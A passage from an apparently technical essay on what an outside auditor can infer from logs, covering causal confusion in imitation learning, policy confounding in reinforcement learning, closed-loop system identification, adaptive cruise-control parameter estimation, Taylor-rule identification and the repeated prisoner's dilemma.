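Later work found two common forms of causal confusion. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes one, the inertia problem. The researchers trained networks on recordings of a programmed driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks received the car's speed along with the camera image. A car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped an instant later, so the networks learned to associate low speed with no throttle. Their cars stopped too often and had trouble setting off again.

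Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed trip to inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. The researchers think this happened because the data lacked variety, since extra hours mostly add ordinary driving.

Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image helped because it encouraged the network to use visual cues. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of trips completed rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

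In one study, two networks had the same design and training data but different random seeds. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other stopped so much that it tended to run out of time. An auditor who fits a single model to a log could mistake a quirk of the seed for a feature of the system, so it's worth fitting several models and comparing them.

The other form is the copycat problem, in which a model learns to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car waiting for a green light. A network that receives two successive frames can work out the driver's previous action, and repeating that action is right at every step except the one when the driver pulls away.

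To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, both for demonstrators and for the models trained to imitate them. They tested six simulated robots, and the imitators' actions were more predictable on all of them. The average squared prediction error for imitators was about a third of that for demonstrators on HalfCheetah and about a thirty-eighth on Humanoid. Imitators with a larger gap in predictability tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

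An auditor could use the same test by letting a fitted model drive in a simulator and comparing its actions with the logged ones. If the model's actions are much easier to predict from its own past than the real system's are from its past, the model is probably repeating itself where the real system was responding to something. But the simulated traffic has to resemble the logged traffic, because quiet roads also make driving more predictable.

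### When the system's own habits line up the inputs

In those cases, the demonstrator follows a sound rule, but the model fitted to its behaviour gets the rule wrong. Sometimes the system under audit has itself learned a shortcut, and its behaviour keeps the shortcut working. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

One of Suau and colleagues' examples is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it, and has to reach the goal of that colour. A trained agent takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. From then on, it can choose the goal from its position alone, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. They then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method,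 could no longer pick the right goal.

In the formal definition, Φ(s) is the part of the state s that the agent uses, a is its action, and R^π is the reward under policy π. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the prediction of the next state. Here do(·) denotes an intervention. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns +1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone placed it on that path regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

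In Diversion, another of their mazes, the agent observes everything. Seven of its eight binary inputs give the column and one gives the row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row input. PPO agents did so, and failed when a diversion sign forced them into the bottom row. Even if a log recorded every input at every step of such an agent's usual route, it could fit two rules equally well, one that uses the row input and one that doesn't.

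Broader experience in training makes these habits less likely. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past attempts, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held 10,000. Replacing 20 percent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the problem in the first maze, though not in a third, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

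*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies the advantage function, which many training methods use to score an action by how much better it is than average for the situation as the agent represents it. Suau proves that this score contains the factor 1 − P(s, a | Φ(s)), so the most common pairs of state and action get less weight. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped when forced off their usual route, while agents trained on raw action values did not. Details such as batch size also matter, which may explain why PPO failed in the earlier mazes even though it normally uses advantages.

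An auditor who knows how a system was trained can therefore judge how likely such habits are. But the evidence comes from tiny mazes and doesn't show how common the problem is in deployed systems.

### Crediting a bystander

Auditors often fit a model to a log and then look at which variables the model uses. Suppose a car brakes exactly when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, which happens in half of all encounters. In 98 percent of encounters, a bystander across the road moves if the pedestrian does and stays still otherwise. If the log records both people perfectly, the auditor can use the other 2 percent to tell which one the car responds to.

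Now suppose parked cars block the camera, so the log has the pedestrian's step wrong in a random 5 percent of cases. The bystander's record then predicts braking with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for the pedestrian's. When the two records disagree, the bystander's correctly predicts whether the car brakes 72 percent of the time. A model fitted for accuracy will therefore follow the bystander's record in those cases, and more data of the same quality will only strengthen the statistical support for doing so.

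In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured how much models trained on real traffic depend on bystanders. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of driving scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the recording vehicle. The researchers treated anyone marked by at least one of the five as relevant, on average 13 percent of road users. They then deleted everyone else and reran the models' predictions of the vehicle's path.

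Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error, up or down, by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25 to 38 percent of the original error. Most of this change doesn't show up in the average error across all scenes. For one model, MultiPath++, that average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because predictions improved in 43 percent of scenes and this largely offset the increases in error elsewhere. In a few scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres.

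| Road users deleted | Average change in error per scene, all models |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users had almost as much effect as deleting all the relevant ones, but there are far more irrelevant ones. When equal numbers were deleted, removing the relevant ones had nearly three times as much effect. The models therefore use the relevant road users, but they also use the others. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may use the others to work out where the road is, even though a map is among the inputs. Parked cars can help locate the road without influencing the driver.

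These results probably overstate how far the models rely on bystanders in ordinary traffic. A street with 87 percent of its road users missing is unusual, and a model may do badly there simply because it has seen few empty streets. The labels also depend on judgement. A single labeller accounted for 24 percent of the relevant road users, and the researchers didn't expect labellers to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, for example, labellers would mark only the one directly ahead, although braking by the front car would eventually affect the recording vehicle.

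Training on more data reduced the models' sensitivity to these deletions. So did randomly removing stationary road users during training, which cut the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. An auditor can also test a fitted model by deleting road users from a log. This shows what the auditor's model relies on, but the auditor would have to run the car's own software on the altered scenes to find out what the car relies on.

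### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of them are a form of covariate shift, meaning that the model meets different inputs in use than it met in training. Feedback makes the shift worse. A learner that brakes by mistake receives "just braked" as its next input, brakes again, and ends up in situations the demonstrator was never in.

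De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can observe both. When every input is observed, the action frequencies in the log match those an experimenter would get by setting the inputs. A model flexible enough to express the right rule would then learn it from unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the failures come from limited data or models that are too simple.

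As evidence, they trained plain imitators on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. On five of the seven, the imitator's average score came within the demonstrator's margin of error. On HalfCheetah, for instance, the imitator scored 4,605 and the demonstrator 4,487 ± 164. On the other two tasks, the imitator scored lower than the demonstrator, by about 3 percent on Walker2d and 8 percent on Hopper. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found imitation to be weak, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show the failures that engineers see in real robots.

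Spencer and colleagues also explain how small errors grow. If a model errs with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's path, its total errors over T steps can grow with T²ε. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the total would grow with Tε. On a 1,000-step trip, a model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps would then make about one error, but with T²ε growth it could, in the worst case, err at almost every step. When the demonstrations cover every situation the learner reaches, a simulator can bring the growth back to Tε. Their method uses the simulator to find the situations the learner meets most and gives them more weight in training.

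The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the auditor looks only at the brake light, the earlier situation confounds the link between the light and braking. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned the light on, and that pedestrian is usually still there, which makes the driver keep braking. As Spencer and colleagues maintain, this confounding disappears once the auditor also accounts for the pedestrian and every other input.

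If the fitted model is too simple or the log too short, a better model or more data will help the auditor. Neither will help if the log omits a cue, and Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden confounder causes failure even with unlimited data. Their argument also requires the log to cover every situation, which it doesn't when two inputs always change together or one never changes, as in the Diversion maze.

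### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a case where the shortcut is part of the quantity being predicted. A large, fixed model controls a robot, and a small network adds corrections to its actions. When the robot goes wrong, a human operator takes over. The small network learns from the difference a_h − a_b, where a_h is the operator's action and a_b is the large model's proposed action.

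If the small network receives the large model's action, a_b, as an input, it can cancel that action by copying a_b with the sign reversed, and it then has to learn the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that fitting the correction with this input is equivalent to imitating the operator directly, whatever the training data. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5 percent of the time. Adding a small network that did not receive a_b raised this to 95 percent, and adding one that did lowered it to 40 percent.

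No amount of data removes this equivalence, but a large enough network with enough examples could learn to imitate the operator well. The small network that performed poorly had only a handful of takeovers to learn from.

The same arithmetic can mislead an auditor who studies how human operators override an automated car. Suppose the auditor models the size of the override, a_h − a_b, using the scene and the software's intended action as inputs. If the operator responds only to the scene, the intended action still gets a weight of −1 because the auditor subtracted it. It will look important however many overrides the log contains. The auditor can avoid this by modelling the operator's action directly.

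### Partial remedies

Recording what a human demonstrator looks at can help narrow down the causes. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator, then trained networks to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where the person had looked. In Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, this raised scores by an average of 27.1 percent over plain imitation. In CARLA, the gain was about 8 percent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. The researchers note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information comes from the past rather than from part of the image. The method could help an auditor study a remote operator or safety driver, but not driving software, which has no gaze to track.

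In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomize the starting conditions of each run instead of questioning the demonstrator. They keep an input if some starting condition is statistically related both to that input and to the actions that follow, and mask it otherwise. Under their assumptions, the method never masks a true cause. One assumption is that the demonstrator responds only to inputs that reflect the real state of the system. That is reasonable for a skilled human, but an auditor can't assume it of software that may have learned to follow the wrong cue.

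## Can the rule be separated from the reactions it provokes?

If a log's timestamps are too coarse to separate actions from reactions, the log can mix the system's decision rule with another agent's, even if it records every input to the system's rule. An auditor who regresses an automated car's action on a nearby driver's then gets a coefficient that may match neither the car's rule nor the driver's.

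### One log entry, two equations

Suppose the log has one entry per second. Let u be the car's change of speed during an entry and y the driver's, both measured from their averages. The car gives way when the driver speeds up, and the driver speeds up to keep the car out:

- u = −Ky + r
- y = Gu + v

K and G are the strengths of the two responses. The term r collects the car's other reasons for changing speed, such as a slow truck ahead, and v collects the driver's. They are independent of each other, and the log contains neither. Substituting one equation into the other gives

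- u = (r − Kv) / (1 + KG)
- y = (Gr + v) / (1 + KG)

Each movement therefore contains both hidden influences. With unlimited data, the slope from regressing u on y is their covariance divided by the variance of y, and the factor (1 + KG)² cancels:

slope = (G var(r) − K var(v)) / (G² var(r) + var(v))

If K = 0.5, G = 1 and the variances are equal, the car's true coefficient is −0.5, but the regression gives +0.25. The auditor would report that the car speeds up to contest the gap, when it actually backs off.

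The slope is a weighted average of two quantities:

slope = w · (1/G) + (1 − w) · (−K), where w = G² var(r) / (G² var(r) + var(v))

The weight w is the share of the variance in the driver's movements that comes from the car's own hidden reasons. When the driver moves mostly for reasons of their own, w is near 0 and the auditor's estimate is close to the car's rule. For example, the estimate is −0.485 when var(v) is a hundred times var(r). As the car's hidden reasons account for more of the variance, w approaches 1 and the estimate approaches 1/G, the inverse of the driver's reaction. The estimate is +0.985 when var(r) is a hundred times var(v).

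The log doesn't reveal w. If r and v are Gaussian and independent from one entry to the next, the log contains only three useful numbers: the variances of u and y and their covariance. The equations have four unknowns, so many pairs of rules fit. These three produce identical logs:

| Car's response to the driver | Driver's response to the car | Variance of r | Variance of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (gives way) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
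| 0 (ignores the driver) | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| +0.25 (contests the gap) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The range narrows if we assume that drivers never slow down because the car speeds up, and that the exchange settles instead of escalating. The car's true coefficient is then at most the estimated slope, here +0.25. The auditor could rule out a very aggressive car, but couldn't tell a mildly aggressive one from a polite one. Measuring G separately would determine K, because each value of G in the table goes with only one value of K.

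### When finer timestamps help

Now suppose the log has ten entries per second, and the driver takes at least one entry to respond. The driver's equation becomes yₜ = Guₜ₋₁ + vₜ, while the car still responds within the same entry. If r and v are drawn independently for each entry, the driver's current movement can't depend on the car's current hidden reasons, so regressing uₜ on yₜ gives the correct value of −0.5.

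Hidden influences often last longer than a tenth of a second, though. A truck ahead slows the car for several seconds, and a driver in a hurry stays in a hurry. Let ρ be the fraction of each hidden influence that carries over to the next entry. The car's hidden reasons a moment ago affected the driver's current movement, and they resemble its hidden reasons now, so the two are correlated again. With the same K, G and variances as before, the estimate is −0.5 + 0.75ρ / (2 − ρ):

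| Carry-over ρ | Estimated coefficient (true value −0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.11 |
| 0.99 | +0.24 |

When ρ is 0.8, the car appears to ignore the driver, and as ρ approaches 1, the estimate returns to +0.25, the same as with coarse timestamps. Logging more often also raises ρ because a given influence then spans more entries, so a carry-over of 0.35 per second becomes about 0.9 per tenth of a second.

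Earlier entries can repair this. If r follows rₜ = 0.9rₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is new in each entry, subtracting 0.9 times the previous entry's equation from the current one gives

uₜ = 0.9uₜ₋₁ − 0.5yₜ + 0.45yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The remaining noise is unrelated to the three variables on the right, so regressing on them recovers −0.5. As in the headlight example, the other two coefficients could reflect either the car's memory or a lasting hidden influence, but the car's immediate response to the driver is −0.5 in both cases.

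The repair works only if at least one side takes longer to respond than the interval between log entries, and the auditor knows which side that is. A human reaction time of half a second is long enough if the log has ten entries per second. Two machines that respond to each other within milliseconds would need a much finer log. The hidden influences on the two sides also have to be independent. Heavy rain that slows both the car and the driver breaks this condition, and noisy sensors can too. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks*, which studies a loop of two connected systems, finds that the usual method no longer converges on the correct answer in either situation. It proposes a version that predicts both signals together and takes outside signals into account.

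### What control engineers found

Engineers have the same problem with factories and heating systems. A controller adjusts an input u in response to an output y, and the engineers want to know how the equipment (the plant) turns u into y. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), most of their records are made while the controller is running, because switching it off would be expensive or unsafe. An auditor similarly can't stop other drivers from reacting. Reports such as Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström's *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976) examined when engineers can identify the plant from such records.

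The auditor wants to identify the controller, and the other agents are the plant. Engineers often have the reverse problem, in which they know the controller and want to identify the plant. The equations are symmetrical, so the engineers' methods carry over once the roles are swapped.

The direct method ignores the feedback and fits a model that predicts one side's next move from everything recorded so far. The regression with earlier entries was an example of this method. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, writes that it requires a delay in the loop, data that vary enough, and a model flexible enough to describe both the system and its hidden noise.

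Enqvist illustrates the last condition with 10,000 samples from a simple plant under feedback. A model with the right structure for the plant but no noise model gave a biased estimate, and adding a suitable noise model made it accurate. Standard spectral analysis, which estimates the response at each frequency separately, was also biased, because it mixes the plant's response with the inverse of the controller's, much as the car regression mixed −K with 1/G. In the Linköping exercise, spectral analysis produced a peak that didn't exist in the true system, with a narrow confidence interval. An auditor could easily mistake such a peak for a real feature of the rule.

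The indirect method uses a recorded outside signal and prior knowledge of one side of the loop. In an audit, the known side could be a test driver who follows a script, with G = 1 and every planned speed change recorded. When the driver plans to speed up by 1 m/s, the car slows by 0.33 m/s and the driver, reacting to that, ends up only 0.67 m/s faster. Knowing G, the auditor can calculate K = 0.5 from the car's 0.33 m/s slowdown. If the auditor wrongly believed that G was 0.5, the result would be K = 0.4. Enqvist warns that any error in the side assumed to be known carries over into the estimate of the other side in this way.

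The joint method treats the car's change and the driver's change as results of the outside signal and divides the first by the second. The result, −0.33 / 0.67 = −0.5, is the rule, and the auditor doesn't need to know G to find it. Instrumental-variable estimation uses the same logic. Anderson and Gevers point out that the joint method can identify both sides of the loop, while the direct method identifies only the side it models. They add that engineers rarely need the feedback side, which is the side an auditor wants. Enqvist notes that the indirect and joint methods are typically less precise than the direct method but don't need an accurate noise model.

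To show how the car reacts to the driver, an outside signal has to move the driver first. Suppose the log instead records instructions that change the car's speed for reasons unrelated to the driver. With K = 0.5 and G = 1, an instruction to speed up by 1 m/s raises both speeds by 0.67 m/s. The ratio of the driver's change to the car's is 1, which is G, so this comparison on its own shows only how the driver reacts to the car.

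### Learning a rule without an outside signal

Without any outside signal, the answer depends on how the other side reacts. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example where the record fits infinitely many plants. It translates easily to pricing. Suppose an algorithm sets its price uₜ from its own last price and a rival's last price yₜ₋₁, all measured from their averages:

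uₜ = 0.5uₜ₋₁ + 0.3yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If the rival always matches the algorithm's price exactly, yₜ₋₁ equals uₜ₋₁, and we can infer from the log only that the two coefficients add up to 0.8. An algorithm that ignores the rival and puts a weight of 0.8 on its own last price would produce the same log, so no delay or amount of data would let us distinguish the two.

If the rival follows only half of each price change for part of the record, the log shows 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 in that part instead of 0.8. The auditor can recover 0.5 and 0.3 from the two sums. Pelckmans proves the equivalent result for a controller that alternates between two settings. The auditor doesn't need to know when the rival switched, because the two prices no longer move in fixed proportion and an ordinary regression can separate their effects.

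A more complicated reaction can also be enough. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, prove that noise alone can identify a plant if the controller is complex enough compared with the family of models under consideration. Their proof assumes a delay in the loop and a family that contains the true plant. In the pricing example, let the rival charge the average of the algorithm's last two prices, so that yₜ = 0.5uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁. The log then shows

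uₜ = 0.65uₜ₋₁ + 0.15uₜ₋₂ + eₜ

If the algorithm remembers only its own last price, the 0.15 must have come through the rival, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the true 0.3. But if the algorithm might remember its last two prices, it could be ignoring the rival. Whether the rival's reaction is complex enough to identify the rule therefore depends on how many of its own past prices the algorithm might remember.

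People seldom react so precisely. Random variation in a driver's response breaks the exact match and helps the auditor, as long as the delay condition holds. The worst cases are more likely to involve one machine following another by a fixed formula.

An identifiable rule can still take a long time to learn. Mišković, Karimi and colleagues write in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that relying on noise alone may require an unreasonably long record. They studied plants with several controls and found that adding an independent outside signal never made the estimates less accurate and usually improved them.

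An auditor can sometimes learn one quantity even when the full system can't be identified. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple loop in which the controller multiplies an error by K and the process multiplies the result by A. The output depends only on the product KA, so gains of 2 and 3 look the same as gains of 3 and 2, but the speed at which the process responds is still identifiable. The paper then shows that temperatures from a heat exchanger under simple feedback can be used to estimate how well heat passes between its two fluids, even when the controller's gain is unknown and its target is fixed. This requires knowing the exchanger's physical equations and its other constants.

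### Adaptive cruise control

The rule is easier to isolate for a car on adaptive cruise control than for a merging car, because the driver in front rarely reacts to the car behind. The leader's speed can therefore be treated as an external input. The car's own speed does affect the gap, but through simple physics, since the gap grows at the leader's speed minus the car's.

However, the two gains cannot be inferred from steady following, as the first example from Wang and colleagues showed. The controller's task is to keep the following steady, so its ordinary log is less informative when it works better.

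Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if error-free data would determine its parameters, at least among nearby values, for almost every starting condition. To test this, they treat each unknown parameter as an extra state that never changes, build a matrix of how the measured gap and its rates of change depend on every state, and check the matrix's rank. The cruise-control model has five states: the gap, the speed, the two gains k₁ and k₂, and the time gap τ. The rank is normally five. It drops to three when the leader drives at constant speed and the gap is already on target, because the columns for the two gains then contain only zeros. The time gap is still identifiable in that case.

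All four car-following models in the study passed the structural test. If an outsider knows the leader's speed and measures the gap, measuring the car's own speed as well adds nothing in theory.

Practical identifiability concerns one particular recording. Wang and colleagues fixed the starting condition and the leader's speed, then searched by computer for two parameter settings that were as far apart as possible but produced nearly the same trajectory. Even when the trajectories had to match almost exactly and the leader's speed varied, the search found such pairs for two of the four models, including the cruise-control model. A good fit to one drive therefore doesn't show that the fitted gains are the car's gains.

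Field data illustrate the difference. In *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units*, Wang, Gunter and colleagues (2019) recorded a 2019 SUV following another car for 15 minutes on a freeway in Nashville. No other car cut in, and the cruise control stayed on throughout. They took the gap and speeds from the SUV's internal data network and estimated the cruise control's parameters in three ways. Batch optimisation simulates the whole drive and adjusts the parameters until the simulated gap matches the recorded one. Least squares chooses the parameters that best predict each log entry from the one before. A particle filter updates many candidate parameter sets as the data arrive.

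They first tried the methods on simulated, noise-free data in which the leader braked and accelerated hard. Batch optimisation and least squares recovered the true parameters exactly. The particle filter, which assumes some noise, gave a k₁ of 0.041 when the true value was 0.08. On the real drive, the three methods disagreed:

| | Batch optimisation | Least squares | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
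| Gap gain k₁ | 0.0227 | 0.0174 | 0.0353 |
| Speed gain k₂ | 0.194 | 0.164 | 0.224 |
| Time gap τ (seconds) | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Average speed error (m/s) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Average gap error (m) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The highest estimate of k₁ is twice the lowest, yet the speed errors differ by only 0.05 m/s. Estimates of the time gap vary by only about 12 percent, which fits the theory that the time gap is easier to estimate from ordinary following than the gains are. All three models also missed the same acceleration, roughly 325 to 375 seconds into the drive, so the SUV's software probably does something the cruise-control formula can't express.

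The auditor may not need the exact gains to tell whether such cars amplify disturbances, so that a small slowdown by the leader grows as it passes back through a line of similar cars and causes a traffic jam. In this model they do if k₁τ²/2 + k₂τ is less than 1. The three fits have different gains, but they give values of about 0.26, 0.20 and 0.31, which all put the SUV well inside the amplifying range.

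### A central bank's interest-rate rule

Economists who study central banks are outside auditors too. They see the interest rate and inflation, and want to know how strongly the bank responds when inflation rises. A Taylor rule is a formula for this response. If its coefficient on inflation is above 1, the bank raises the interest rate by more than the rise in inflation, which keeps inflation determinate in the standard "new-Keynesian" theory. In an influential 2000 study, Clarida, Galí and Gertler estimated that the US Federal Reserve's coefficient was below 1 before 1980 and above 1 afterwards, and many economists concluded that this change had brought inflation under control.

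Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argues that such regressions can't support that conclusion. Leaving out constants, his simplest model has three equations:

- iₜ = Eₜπₜ₊₁
- iₜ = φπₜ + xₜ
- xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation and φ is how strongly the bank responds to inflation. The first equation describes the public. Lenders want an interest rate that covers the inflation they expect, and Eₜ denotes that expectation. The second equation is the bank's rule. The policy shock x is everything else that influences the bank, such as a financial crisis, and a fraction ρ of it carries over to the next period.

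Setting the two expressions for the interest rate equal gives Eₜπₜ₊₁ = φπₜ + xₜ. If φ is greater than 1, expected inflation grows without limit on every path except one, and the theory assumes that the economy is on that one. To find it, suppose that inflation is a fixed multiple of the shock, πₜ = cxₜ. Then expected inflation is cρxₜ, so cρ = φc + 1, and

πₜ = −xₜ / (φ − ρ)

Expected inflation is therefore ρπₜ, and by the first equation

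iₜ = ρπₜ

A regression of the interest rate on inflation returns ρ, the persistence of the policy shock, rather than φ. If ρ = 0.7, a bank with φ = 1.5 and shocks of typical size 0.8 produces the same interest rates and inflation as a bank with φ = 3 and shocks of typical size 2.3. The regression gives 0.7 for both, and an economist might wrongly conclude that neither bank responds strongly enough.

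This is the extreme case of the two-equation formula, with w = 1. The bank's hidden shock causes all the movement in inflation, so the regression recovers the public's side of the relationship, not the bank's. Finer timestamps wouldn't help, because people in the model see the shock and adjust immediately. Earlier inflation doesn't work as an instrument either, because it predicts current inflation with coefficient ρ and the current interest rate with coefficient ρ², and the ratio is ρ again. If the shock doesn't persist, earlier inflation predicts neither.

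Cochrane's deeper objection is that economists can never observe the response they need to measure. In the theory, a φ above 1 matters because of what the bank would do if inflation left its stable path. But inflation always jumps to that path, so the bank never carries out the threatened response. He shows that a φ below 1 can generate the same data, so economists can't even test whether φ is above 1.

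Backus, Chernov and Zin (2013), in *Identifying Taylor Rules in Macro-Finance Models*, agree that the rule isn't identified if economists know nothing about the shock. They show what it would take to identify it. Suppose n measurable forces drive the economy. Economists can estimate how much each force moves the interest rate (a) and inflation (b). For each force, the rule implies

a = φb + d

where d is the force's effect on the policy shock. That makes n equations with n + 1 unknowns, so one restriction on the shock is enough. For example, suppose some force raises inflation by 0.6 points and the interest rate by 0.9, and economists know that it doesn't enter the policy shock. Then d is zero for that force and φ = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A rule that also responds to economic output has two parameters and needs two restrictions.

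Backus and colleagues expected data on long-term interest rates to help, but found that such data can be used to identify the forces driving the economy, not which of them enter the shock. They leave open which restrictions are plausible, and Cochrane disagrees with them on this point. He points out that, under the same theory, a central bank should adjust its interest rate directly to many of these forces. If the bank does so, those forces become part of what economists record as the policy shock, and d isn't zero.

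Other economists argue that the error is small in practice. In *Taylor Rule Estimation by OLS*, Carvalho, Nechio and Tristão (2021) use a model in which changes in technology also move inflation. They prove that the error of an ordinary regression is proportional to the share of inflation's variance that comes from policy shocks, which corresponds to w in the car example. That share is 4.88 percent in Smets and Wouters's widely used model of the US economy. If w were 0.05 for the merging car, the regression would give −0.425 instead of −0.5, which is close enough for many purposes.

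Carvalho and colleagues simulated a small model with persistent policy shocks and a true response of 1.5. With 80 quarters of data, regression estimates centred on about 1.3. Estimates that used earlier data as instruments centred on the same value but varied more. They also put the estimated rules back into the Smets and Wouters model, and the simulated economy reacted to a policy shock much as it had under the true rule. On actual US data, the two methods gave similar results.

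That last agreement is weak evidence, since the two methods can share an error. In Cochrane's model both return exactly ρ, and in the simulations with persistent shocks both estimates were about 0.2 too low. The 4.88 percent isn't independent evidence either. It comes from an estimated model, and separating policy shocks from the bank's normal responses in such a model requires the kind of restriction that Cochrane disputes.

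Whether a small error matters also depends on the question. When the true response in the simulations was 1.01, just above the threshold of 1, more than half of the estimates fell below the threshold with either method. An error of that size hardly affects a forecast, but it can reverse the conclusion about whether policy kept inflation stable. Brault, Haque and Phaneuf (2024) revisit that question for the decades after the Second World War and conclude that, depending on the period, estimated Taylor rules are probably not reliable enough to answer it.

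## What can logs say about situations that never occurred?

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of cooperation in game theory. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on earlier rounds.

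Suppose a system has played 10,000 rounds with a partner who always cooperates, and has cooperated every time. At least three rules produce exactly this log:

- Always cooperate.
- Tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move.
- Never forgive: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect in every later round.

The three rules differ only in how they respond to a defection, and this partner never defects. Although the log records every input and the exact order of the moves, it can't be used to distinguish the rules, and another million rounds with this partner wouldn't change that.

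If the partner defects once and the system still cooperates in the next round, the system is following "always cooperate". If the system defects, it could be following either tit for tat or "never forgive". Both rules keep defecting for as long as the partner does, so the auditor can tell them apart only if the partner cooperates again. One round later, tit for tat cooperates and "never forgive" still defects.

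There are many other rules to consider. A rule that looks back one round and never randomises consists of a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which makes 2⁵ = 32 rules. The log of constant cooperation determines the first move and the response to mutual cooperation, so eight rules remain. Four of these cooperate even after the partner defects. Since they never defect themselves, they behave exactly like "always cooperate" with any partner. The other four retaliate, and differ in what they do afterwards. Besides tit for tat and "never forgive", they include "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1, and "retaliate once", which defects for one round and then cooperates again. A partner who follows the script in the first row gets a different response from each rule:

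| | Moves in rounds 1 to 9 (C = cooperate, D = defect) |
|---|---|
| Partner's script | C C D D C C D C C |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C C C C |
| Tit for tat | C C C D D C C D C |
| Never forgive | C C C D D D D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C D C C C D D |
| Retaliate once | C C C D C C C D C |

No fixed script of test moves can identify every rule with a longer memory, because a rule could cooperate through ten defections and retaliate after the eleventh. The auditor also gets only one attempt with a system that never stops retaliating once it starts, unless someone can reset it.

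Rules that punish defection are also hard to observe because they give partners a reason not to defect, so the log may never contain the punishment. Cochrane's central bank is an extreme case, since it never has to carry out its threat. The system's own habits can also keep situations out of the log, as in the mazes where a trained agent never left its usual route.

### A perfect copy that others can exploit

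Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study what happens when someone copies a rule from such a log. Their example is a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers. A new version learns to imitate the recommendations of the old one. Let Jᵢ(σ) be driver i's expected total reward when everyone follows the recommendations of version σ. The value gap is the most that any driver loses from the switch if everyone obeys:

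value gap = maxᵢ [Jᵢ(old) − Jᵢ(new)]

Drivers may not obey, however. Let φ be a deviation, meaning a rule by which one driver replaces recommended actions with others. The regret of a version is the most that any one driver could gain by deviating while everyone else obeys:

R(σ) = maxᵢ max_φ [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)]

The regret gap is R(new) − R(old). It measures how much more tempting it is to deviate from the copy than from the original.

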